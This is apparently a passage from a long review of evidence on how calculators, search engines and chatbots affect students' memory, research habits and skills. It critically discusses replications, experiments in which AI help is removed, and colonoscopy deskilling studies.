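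A student who sets up the equations herself and asks AI only to do the algebra is using it much like a calculator. If she has already learned algebra, the calculator studies are fairly good evidence about her. The comparison fails for a student who pastes in the whole question. Both students can use the same chatbot, so a school cannot permit one use and prevent the other just by deciding which devices to allow.

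Calculators and chatbots also differ in reliability, which matters more for research than for mathematics. A calculator's wrong answers nearly always come from user error, such as a wrong key or a wrong method. The best chatbots now seldom get school mathematics wrong, but they can still misrepresent a source or leave out an important objection. A student can often catch a bad calculation with a rough estimate, but she has no equally quick way to tell whether a summary of the evidence on rent control is fair, and may have to read the sources herself. If many undergraduates accept 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9, we should not expect them to check fluent prose more carefully.

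The calculator precedent is most useful for exams. Separate papers with and without calculators let examiners test both what pupils could do alone and what they could do with the tool. Schools can do the same with AI, since a supervised exam can exclude a chatbot as easily as a calculator, but a three-week research project done at home is much harder to supervise. Chatbots also reached most students in about three years, while schools had longer to adapt to calculators. Fifteen years passed between the NCTM's first encouragement of calculators and its 1989 standards, and the argument was still going on when it published *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999).

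Calculators took over a small and well-defined set of skills. Lynn Steen, then president of the Mathematical Association of America, complained to the Los Angeles Times that schools spent too much time on things machines do better and too little on "things that people can do uniquely". With calculators, teachers could easily name those things: setting up the problem, choosing the method and judging the answer. Chatbots can do all of these, and can also read and write. Applying Steen's rule to chatbots would leave schools much less to teach, so they need another basis for deciding what students should practise, such as whether students need a skill to learn the next one or to check the machine's work.

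## Search engines, memory and the move to chatbot answers

The search engine is a closer precedent for AI than the calculator when students look up facts or find sources, because calculators do neither. The worry that such tools weaken memory is much older. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that writing will make learners forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of practising recall, and that they will seem wise without being wise. Psychologists have tested both complaints on people who use search engines.

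### Four experiments on the "Google effect"

The last three of the four experiments in *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) tested memory. In the first, 46 American undergraduates answered blocks of easy and hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each block, they pressed a key to report the colour of words on a screen while keeping a six-digit number in mind. People tend to respond more slowly when a word is already on their mind, because it distracts them from the colour. The students were slower on computer words such as "Google" than on other words, especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that people who lack an answer start thinking about computers.

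In the second experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. The researchers told some that the computer would save the statements and others that it would erase them. They also asked some people in each group to try to remember what they typed. Participants who expected the computer to save the statements recalled fewer of them. Asking people to remember made no significant difference.

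In the third experiment, participants learned after typing each statement whether the computer had erased it, saved it, or saved it in a particular folder. They later recognised the erased statements best. In the fourth, the computer saved every statement in a folder with a generic name such as "facts" or "items", and participants remembered the folder more often than the statement. This last result is less striking than it sounds, because a few folder names are easier to remember than a long list of trivia.

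The term "Google effect" usually refers to the finding that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the memory study did not involve the internet, and that participants might have behaved the same way if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. If so, the effect would apply to anything people trust to keep information for them.

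### What happened when others repeated the work

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published repeats of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including the one with coloured words. Their repeat of that experiment, with 234 participants, found no significant effect. Betsy Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and had given people one number to remember for a whole block, whereas her team gave a new number before every word. She also noted that her team had run the original in 2006, so its computer words, which included "Altavista" and "Netscape", were out of date. Camerer's team had asked the original researchers for their materials and received none.

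Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tried to replicate the effect in Berlin. He followed most of Sparrow's advice, using fresh German words and a new number each time. After hard questions, participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words. After easy questions, they took 901 and 830, so they were slower on computer words after easy questions rather than after hard ones, as the effect predicts. By his calculation, the data were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. He had to depart from his registered plan by dropping participants over 44, because the original sample consisted of students, which left 89 people.

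Both failed replications of the Google effect concern the experiment with coloured words, which measured reaction times rather than memory, though many summaries report that the effect "failed to replicate". Schooler and Storm repeated a memory experiment and found that people remembered less of what they had saved only if they had already seen that saved files would still be there later. That makes sense, since people shouldn't rely on storage they have no reason to trust. Storm and Stone found that saving one file helped people remember the material they studied next, presumably because they could stop trying to remember the first.

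Gong and Yang (2024), in a review also called *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 studies and found the effect stronger among people who browse on phones than among computer users. People who already knew more were less susceptible. This may not mean that search engines are worse for beginners' memory, because much of the pooled evidence is correlational, and people who know a lot about a subject remember new facts about it more easily with or without a search engine.

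The memory effect is therefore fairly well supported, at least when people trust the place where the information is stored. The claim that people automatically think of the internet when they are stumped now has little support.

### Confidence and habit

Thamus's second complaint was about people who seem wise, including to themselves. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this. In the basic design, some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, with no chance to look anything up. Those who had searched online rated themselves higher.

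Reading about how zips work teaches nobody about the weather, so what participants had just read did not justify their extra confidence. The researchers interpret this as searchers blurring what they know with what they can find. However, participants only rated their knowledge, so the experiments do not measure whether searching made anyone's explanations worse. A student with this false confidence may stop revising too early. After an evening of searching on rent control, she may feel ready for an exam on housing policy in general.

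Searching also seems to encourage more searching. Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin (2017) had some people answer difficult questions with the internet and others from memory, then gave everyone easier questions and let them choose whether to search. Those who had just used the internet were more likely to use it again, even for questions they could probably have answered themselves. One laboratory session cannot show a lasting habit, but it suggests how one could start. Each lookup also replaces some retrieval practice.

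### Forgetting a fact and losing a skill

Losing the ability to tell a reliable history site from a propaganda site is a greater loss for a student than forgetting the year of the Treaty of Versailles, which she can look up in ten seconds. The experiments above concern forgetting facts that are easy to look up. None of them tested whether people who rely on search engines become worse at finding sources, reading them or reasoning from them.

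Using search engines may even make people better at finding information, since it gives them practice. Participants in the fourth Sparrow experiment were good at remembering where things were, which fits this idea. In 2012 Lav Varshney showed that the number of works cited in doctoral theses had risen over time. He took this as a sign that researchers now remember where information is instead of the information itself. But there is also more to cite each year, and scholars can cite works they haven't read.

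The two kinds of loss are connected. Reading well draws on stored knowledge, so someone who remembers almost nothing will eventually read worse too. But the Google effect studies did not follow participants long enough to test this.

How search engines perform also depends on what they are compared with. In one small brain-scanning study, people who had learned facts from the internet recalled them less accurately than people who had learned them from an encyclopedia. Web search was the easier option in that study, but it demands more effort than the chatbots in the experiments below.

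### Which steps each tool takes over

Suppose a student has to answer "Does rent control make housing cheaper?" and cite sources. The table lists what she has to do herself with a conventional search engine and what a chatbot can do for her.

| Step | With a search engine | With a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | She decides what "cheaper" means and turns it into search terms | She can paste in the assignment, and the answer adopts some meaning of "cheaper" |
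| Finding sources | The engine ranks pages, and she chooses which to open | The chatbot selects the sources, or answers without any |
| Reading | She reads the pages, or parts of them | She reads a summary |
| Judging trust | She can see that a landlords' association published the page | Claims from different publishers arrive in one voice, with links at best |
| Combining | She works out why two studies disagree | The summary has already settled or smoothed over the disagreement |
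| Checking | She goes back to pages she has already opened | She has to open the sources for the first time |

Jin Ho Yun, a marketing professor who studies this change, told New Mexico State University's news service that AI systems "don't just find information, they pre-package it". Search engines had already taken over some of the work of deciding which pages deserve attention, because they rank results. They leave other steps to the student, but she can skip them. If she opens the top result and paraphrases it, she hasn't compared any sources, and a chatbot's summary of six might well serve her better.

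Students can use a chatbot without reading less. In the Middlebury College experiment by Contractor and Reyes, AI moved students' time towards reading and searching. A student can ask a chatbot which search terms economists use for rent control, or what a "natural experiment" is, and then read the studies herself.

Search engines and chatbots have also become more alike. Google now places an AI summary above many of its results, and the main chatbots search the web and give links. The two columns of the table therefore describe two ways of working more than two products. The important difference is whether the student sees the sources before someone else's conclusion, after it, or not at all.

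### Chatbots against web search

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, seven studies with a combined 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic from either a chatbot or web links, then wrote advice about it for someone else.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people recruited online learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or Google. Differences in the facts ChatGPT and Google supplied could have affected those results, so in the second experiment the researchers gave all 1,979 participants the same material, either as a set of linked websites or as a chatbot-style summary. In the third, both groups used Google to learn how to lead a healthier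 life, one from its ordinary links and the other from its AI Overview.

Each time, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things, put less thought into their advice, and wrote advice that was shorter and more like everyone else's. Their advice also contained fewer factual references, according to Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*. Melumad and Yun then showed the advice to 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic. These readers found the chatbot groups' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

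Adding links to the chatbot's answers did not solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reported that in one experiment with about 800 people, only about one in four of those given links clicked on any. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old fashioned web search*, Melumad explained that people who already had a summary were not motivated to explore the original sources.

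These results come from large samples and several variations of the experiment, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the measure of "depth of knowledge" combines participants' own reports with the quality of their advice, which depends on effort as well as knowledge. Someone who knows ten facts about tomatoes but feels no ownership of the advice may write down only four. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to work hard with either tool. The chatbot users also spent less time learning, so they may have learned as much per minute but stopped sooner.

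For *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) gave 91 students at a German university a fixed 20 minutes to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are a health risk, so that they could advise a fictitious friend. The study took place in spring 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 47 students to Google and 44 to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. They excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, who might already know the answer. Afterwards, the students wrote a recommendation with reasons, without notes, web pages or the chatbot. This was a kind of unassisted test, although it came immediately after the research.

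The researchers scored each answer by counting how many of seven relevant points it mentioned, for example that sprays are riskier because people can inhale the particles. The Google group averaged 1.87 points and the ChatGPT group 1.20. The standard deviations were 1.10 and 0.77, which combine to about 0.95, so the difference is

(1.20 − 1.87) / 0.95 ≈ −0.7 SD.

This effect is large, but it amounts to two-thirds of a point on a task where nobody mentioned more than four. Counting points is also a rough measure of reasoning, because a student who lists three facts scores higher than one who explains a single risk carefully.

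ChatGPT users also found the work easier. On a seven-point scale of the mental effort of understanding the material, they averaged 3.14, against 4.79 for the Google group. Differences on this scale could statistically account for the whole gap between the groups' answers. That fits the idea that easy research leads to shallow processing, but the analysis was exploratory. Also, one question on the scale asked whether it was difficult to connect the central content, and a student who agreed may have been thinking hard or just confused.

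A more mundane explanation for the gap is that GPT-3.5 may have mentioned fewer of the seven points than the web pages did, since Stadler and colleagues did not control what information the two tools gave students. Current models are much better and can search the web. The second Melumad and Yun experiment rules out this explanation for its own results, because both groups had the same facts, but it did not fix the time. Each study addresses a weakness in the other, and both favour web search. A single experiment that fixed both the facts and the time, and tested knowledge a week later, would be more convincing than the two together.

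The studies differ on whether chatbots make people think alike. Melumad and Yun found that advice based on summaries was more uniform. In the German study, 28 of the 44 ChatGPT users and 24 of the 47 Google users recommended the sunscreen, and the spread of opinions did not differ significantly. But the studies used different measures. Students can reach opposite conclusions in similar words, and a three-way count of for, neutral and against would not detect the similarity.

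### Using both tools

Most students can use both a chatbot and a search engine. In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) assigned 96 students at a Chinese vocational college to use a chatbot, web search, or both. The chatbot ran GPT-5.3, and the search engine was a version of Bing without AI summaries. The students had up to 20 minutes for a problem about after-sales service rules in online shopping, with some conflicting or incomplete information. They then had 10 minutes for a similar problem with the same tools. The researchers tracked their eye movements and recorded their screens.

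| Measure | Chatbot only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the two tasks | 24.2 min | 29.1 min | 26.8 min |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Trust in the tool's help (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
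| Score on the second task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with both tools did best on the second task, scoring about 1.3 SD above the chatbot group and about 0.7 SD above the web search group. They also took less time than the web search group. The difference between the web search and chatbot groups was not statistically significant, but with 32 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Students who had only the chatbot trusted their tool the most and did the least checking.

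Some of these differences follow from the rules of the experiment. Students with only the chatbot could not open outside web pages, so they could check an answer only by asking the same chatbot for another source. Markers also gave credit for the quality of sources, which favoured the groups with web access. The web search group scored zero for copying because those students had no AI text to copy.

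Everyone kept their tools for the second task, so the scores measure performance with those tools rather than learning. Ma and colleagues also told all the students to check claims and revise their answers, and 78% of those with both tools tried to check a claim. In Melumad and Yun's study, where nothing required checking, about a quarter of people who were shown links clicked one. The gap suggests how much such an instruction might matter, although the people, tasks and measures differ too much for a clean comparison. Still, a teacher who wants students to check sources would be unwise to rely on links alone.

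### Checking a source through a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that rent control cut the number of rented homes in a city by 15%, and links to a study. The study might not contain that figure, or the figure might apply only to one type of building or a few unusual years. Or the figure might be right, but four other studies might have found something different. The student can catch the first problem by opening the link and the second by reading the study carefully, but has to search independently to find the other studies.

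Experienced fact-checkers use a method called lateral reading. They leave an unfamiliar page almost at once and look up what others say about its publisher. A list of search results makes this natural, because the other sources are already in view. A student using a chatbot can quickly ask who funded a study, but the reply is another summary that she has to trust or check.

People often fail to notice when a source they rely on is wrong. Evan Risko and colleagues secretly altered lists that participants had stored outside their own memory. Many participants overlooked the changes and later "remembered" the false items. Trattner describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which a chatbot's imperfect fact-checks made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they had the help. The calculator experiments had similar results for arithmetic.

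An AI assistant's design can make people more wary of it. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, also described by Trattner, some versions of a misleading AI assistant only displayed a cue about verification, while others allowed or required users to take a verification step. Users who could or had to take that step trusted the assistant less, which was an improvement because the assistant was misleading. The experiment did not test whether they later checked other systems more carefully.

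### After months of chatbot use

There is little direct evidence on whether students get worse at searching or checking sources after sustained chatbot use. The comparisons with web search above each took place within a single session, so even the best of them show what people do with a chatbot, not how a year of using one affects them. Research on everyday behaviour has not filled the gap. In *Beyond Search*, a study of how chatbots interact with ordinary searching and browsing, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) noted that little was known about how adopting a chatbot changes people's use of the rest of the web.

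A four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues, summarised by Trattner, is the closest thing to a longer study of checking. Participants judged whether claims were true, discussed them with an AI system, and judged again. The discussions immediately improved their judgments. Their accuracy before each discussion did not detectably improve from week to week, so the discussions had taught them little that they could use alone. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI declined over the four weeks.

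That decline is the closest these studies come to showing erosion of a research skill. It is weak evidence because no group went through the four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder claims in the later weeks could also explain it. Judging claims is also only one part of research.

A convincing study would randomly assign students to do their research with or without chatbots for a year. Before and after that year, researchers would give every student an open question and ordinary web search but no AI, then record which sources they opened, what they checked and how well they combined the results. This would be hard to run now because few students would agree to give up AI for a year, and researchers could not easily tell who had done so. Comparing two ways of using a chatbot would be more practical, for instance by having half the students read two sources before they see any summary.

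## Short experiments in which AI help is suddenly removed

Researchers have recently completed several experiments that give some participants AI help and then remove it. Such an experiment can fit into an hour and costs little, while a year-long trial of chatbots is hard to run. Participants are randomly assigned to get AI or not, so a gap between the groups on the final unassisted test is good evidence that access to AI caused it, but it is much harder to tell what the gap consists of.

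### Fractions with and without GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a combined 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and getting harder. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared and everyone did the last three problems alone. The instructions had said that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.

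Participants who answered wrongly saw the correct solution, and anyone could press a button to skip a problem. Everyone received $2.60 however well they did.

On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% on average and the control group 74%, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. Because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

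This first experiment had a serious flaw. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, even if they could not do fractions themselves. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls (26%) but only 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%). The AI group therefore kept most of its weakest members while the control group lost them.

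By a rough calculation, the unequal exclusion rates could explain roughly half the gap or more. Removing another 44 people from the AI group would have made the rates equal. If those 44 solved 10% of the final problems, the other 141 averaged about 72%, almost the same as the controls. If the 44 solved 30%, the others averaged about 65%, which leaves roughly half the gap.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 new participants. Everyone took a pretest of three easy problems before anyone had AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also got a sidebar showing solutions from the pretest, which disappeared when the AI group lost the assistant.

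With these changes the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD. On a three-problem test, that is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not. Among the roughly 280 people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group solved 78% and the controls 85%, so weak participants probably did not cause the remaining gap.

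### Reading questions

The third experiment used SAT-style reading questions. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and asked how the second text's author would respond to the first. The 201 participants answered five questions with either GPT-5 or a panel of test-taking tips, and then three more alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, controls | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
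|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, participants who had used AI performed worse than the controls once it was removed. The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The largest and best-designed experiment found no significant difference in skipping, and the first had the flawed exclusions. In the reading experiment, the percentages amount to about 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three among the controls, so as few as seven people giving up on the whole test could have produced the difference. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

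The skip button measures a narrow kind of persistence, because participants who skipped got the same pay and finished sooner, whereas a student who gives up on her coursework usually gets a lower mark.

### People who mainly took answers

After the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they used it mainly to get answers. The pretest scores below are each group's final score minus its reported change.

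| Use of the assistant | People | Pretest | Final test | Skipped in final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but they chose how to use it. Those who took answers may have been more tired, more hurried or less interested in fractions, and might have done badly on the final test anyway. The results therefore don't establish that taking answers does the damage and that asking for hints is safe, though research on learning predicts this.

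The 37 people who ignored the assistant practised alone, as the controls did, but scored 12 points higher. An assistant they did not use is very unlikely to have taught them fractions, so they probably differed from the average control in ways that three easy questions could not detect.

The randomised comparison allows a rough check. If access to AI made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored the assistant, the 61% who took answers must account for the entire six-point gap, which means they lost about 6 / 0.61 ≈ 10 points on average. That is close to the 12 points by which they trailed the controls. Taking answers may well have caused most of the gap, but this depends on the assumption about everyone else, and the six-point estimate is imprecise.

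*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. In the study, 111 adults played the end of a game with an AI coach that would give them the best move if asked, then played two similar positions alone. People who explained their own thinking to the coach tended to play better afterwards, and people who asked for the solution tended to play worse. These participants also chose how to use the coach, so this is only a correlation.

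### What the gap could mean

The controls were practising while most of the AI group copied answers, so missed practice may explain part of the gap. The gap may also come from a drop in motivation, if people who have just had instant answers dislike going back to working by hand and stop trying for a few minutes. The most alarming possibility is that AI damaged an ability the AI group already had.

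Several details of the fraction experiments suggest that AI users missed out on useful practice. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared in the practice set, so controls who had worked it out earlier had an advantage. The final test was also harder than the pretest, since two of its problems took more than one step. Controls still scored about the same on both, which suggests they had improved in between.

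Missed practice is a less obvious explanation for the reading results, because answering five questions will hardly make an adult a better reader. But the practice and test questions were very similar in form, so the control group may have learned what a right answer tends to look like.

The skipping suggests that motivation also matters. Liu and colleagues counted skipped fraction problems as wrong, but even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each fraction experiment (9 of 17 points, and 3 of 6). The rest comes from wrong answers, though careless attempts could also produce those. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that instant help changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work starts to feel slow.

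These results are not good evidence that using AI damaged an existing ability. The people who took answers from the AI scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the pretest, but the final test was harder. They also seem unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes.

A study could better separate these explanations by adding a group that spends the practice period on unrelated work, as Trattner recommends, and a delayed test. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

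### Heavy and light users in logic puzzles

Paying people for results should make them less tempted to stop trying. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) offered participants a bonus of up to $3.50 for solving logic puzzles, in which they used a set of clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then with or without AI help for 20 minutes, then alone for another 8. The researchers analysed data from 132 adults, all with degrees.

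The "AI" was a simple simulation rather than a chatbot. On request, it revealed the correct position of one object in the low-information version and three in the high-information version. Participants could ask once per puzzle, and those who asked earned a fifth of a point less for solving it.

Most people got better during the hour. The median participant placed 1.89 objects correctly per minute at the start and 3.35 at the end. Wu and colleagues then compared people who had used the help with non-users who had performed similarly in the first phase:

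| Last phase, without help | Users: objects correct (of 6) | Matched non-users: objects correct (of 6) | Users: seconds per puzzle | Matched non-users: seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users (over 40% of puzzles) | 4.15 | 4.99 | 116 | 78 |
| Light users (up to 40%) | 4.95 | 4.61 | not significantly different | not significantly different |

Heavy users were slower and less accurate than their matches, while light users did about as well as theirs or slightly better. Matching on early scores is fairer than comparing all users with all non-users, but it has the same weakness as Liu's split. Two people can score alike in the first eight minutes and still differ in how quickly they learn. The one struggling to find a method will probably ask for more help, and her weak final score may come from that struggle rather than from the help. There were also only 24 heavy users.

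People who got help were randomly assigned either a high-information or a low-information version. Those with the high-information version did about as well in the last phase as people with no help at all. Those with the low-information version did worse, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). If less help always meant more learning, the low-information group should have done better than the high-information group.

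A likely reason is that revealing one random position is a poor hint. It sometimes repeated information already in a clue, and it didn't show people how to reason. Wu and colleagues suspect that it interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier. We can't infer much from this result about guided tutors, whose hints should respond to the step where a student is stuck, but it does show that limiting help is not enough to make it educational.

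The averages for the high-information version may also hide a difference between stronger and weaker participants. In the last phase, participants who had started in the top half placed 5.19 objects per minute, and those who had started in the bottom half placed 2.63. Without any help, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. Weaker participants asked for help sooner and more often. They were also a little more likely to believe they had found a strategy, which fits the prediction that people who rely on AI overestimate what they can do alone. These subgroups contained only about 20 people each, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

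### Programmers learning a new library

In the experiments so far, people practised something they could already do to some extent. Shen and Tamkin (2026), working at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, tested learning from scratch in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

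InfoQ (2026) reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 SD. AI did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time.

This is clearly a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, because the AI group did not know Trio beforehand. Most participants had been programming for at least seven years, but as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, experienced professionals are still learners when they use an unfamiliar library.

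The quiz results also give some evidence about what causes the gap. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, while both groups had read plenty of code. Missed practice explains this pattern better than a general loss of motivation, which should have lowered scores on every type of question. The pattern also supports the prediction that people do worst on the parts of a task that AI did for them. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and the quiz had only 14 questions.

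From screen recordings, they also sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
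| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without AI. The top score comes from two people and could easily be luck. The four lowest scorers were also the slowest, and they asked the chatbot many questions. They were asking it to find their mistakes for them, so frequent interaction with a chatbot does not mean that someone is learning.

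The trial probably led to more copying than a course would, because participants received a flat $150 and were told to finish as quickly as they could. Students with an exam coming have more reason to slow down, although many also rush their homework.

In online experiments of this kind, people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of that group did, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help but could not watch them. If the control group cheated during practice, the true gap is probably larger than the reported one, and if they cheated on the final test, it is probably smaller.

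### A business problem in Argentina

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no harm in an experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a delivery service or an appliance shop. They read a short report, then wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, everyone answered three questions without it, including one about the root cause of the problem. Good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

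With AI, replies scored 1.24 SD higher among people with less education and 0.83 SD higher among people with more. On the questions afterwards, the less educated group still scored 0.17 SD higher than similar people who had never had AI. The more educated group scored 0.07 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' because the two tests asked for different things. Liu's participants had to solve further problems, while Cruces's answered questions about the case they had just worked on. A participant whom the assistant had told why the café was losing customers only had to remember the reason a few minutes later, whereas a control participant who never worked it out could not name it. The gain came entirely from the question about the root cause, and the assistant had no effect on answers to the two multiple-choice questions. Cruces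 and colleagues speak of gains that "carry over" and avoid the word "learning" because nobody had to solve a new case.

The result does count against the idea that people generally put in much less effort once AI is removed. The participants had money at stake, as they did in Wu's experiment, where the high-information help also did no harm on average. Liu's and Shen's participants, who did worse after AI, received flat pay. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether pay explains the different results, but it would be easy to repeat the fraction experiment and pay people for correct answers.

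Cruces and colleagues also found that, among people who had the assistant help with much of the task, those who spent longer on it scored about 0.67 SD higher on the later questions than those who finished quickly. The two groups' replies to the boss had been equally good. People who take their time may just be more careful, but the result is also what we would expect if AI's explanations help only those who study them.

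The participants in all these experiments were adults. Kubilay and Mumcu (2026), in *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, registered a plan for a withdrawal experiment with about 2,500 students aged 16 to 18, to run between April and June 2026. Four groups would have access to an AI solution, either immediately or after a delay, and the solution would be either right or wrong. A fifth group would have no AI. Everyone would then solve a second problem alone, for a reward. Comparing immediate with delayed access is a good test of whether students benefit from trying first, because students are assigned the order at random rather than choosing it. However, the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more, so they could easily miss an effect as small as the six-point gap in Liu's second experiment.

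### Doctors who already had the skill

To study skill loss, researchers need people who were already good at something before they had AI. The best-known example of such a study comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

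These doctors had practised the skill for years, so never having learned it cannot explain the fall. The measure also matters to patients because a missed adenoma may become cancer.

But doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who continued working without it. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the fall. Patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the season or workload may have affected the results. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

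A later Norwegian study followed doctors for longer and did not find a lasting decline. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
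|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly from before AI was introduced to after it was removed. For experienced doctors, the estimates are consistent with a modest decline but not with one as large as the Polish study found, although the two studies counted different types of growths.

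This study also lacked a comparison group. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so more than a year of extra practice could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp may still know what polyps look like but scan the screen less carefully when the AI is off. If so, the habit could fade once the doctor stops using AI completely.

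## Trials lasting weeks or months in schools, universities and chess clubs

The experiments with fractions, reading questions and code each took about an hour, and none of the participants had a course to pass. Longer trials study AI use in real classes and clubs, where people want or need to learn the material and have time to form habits. But a long trial does not always show whether an effect lasts, because it can run for a whole semester and still test participants a few minutes after each lesson.

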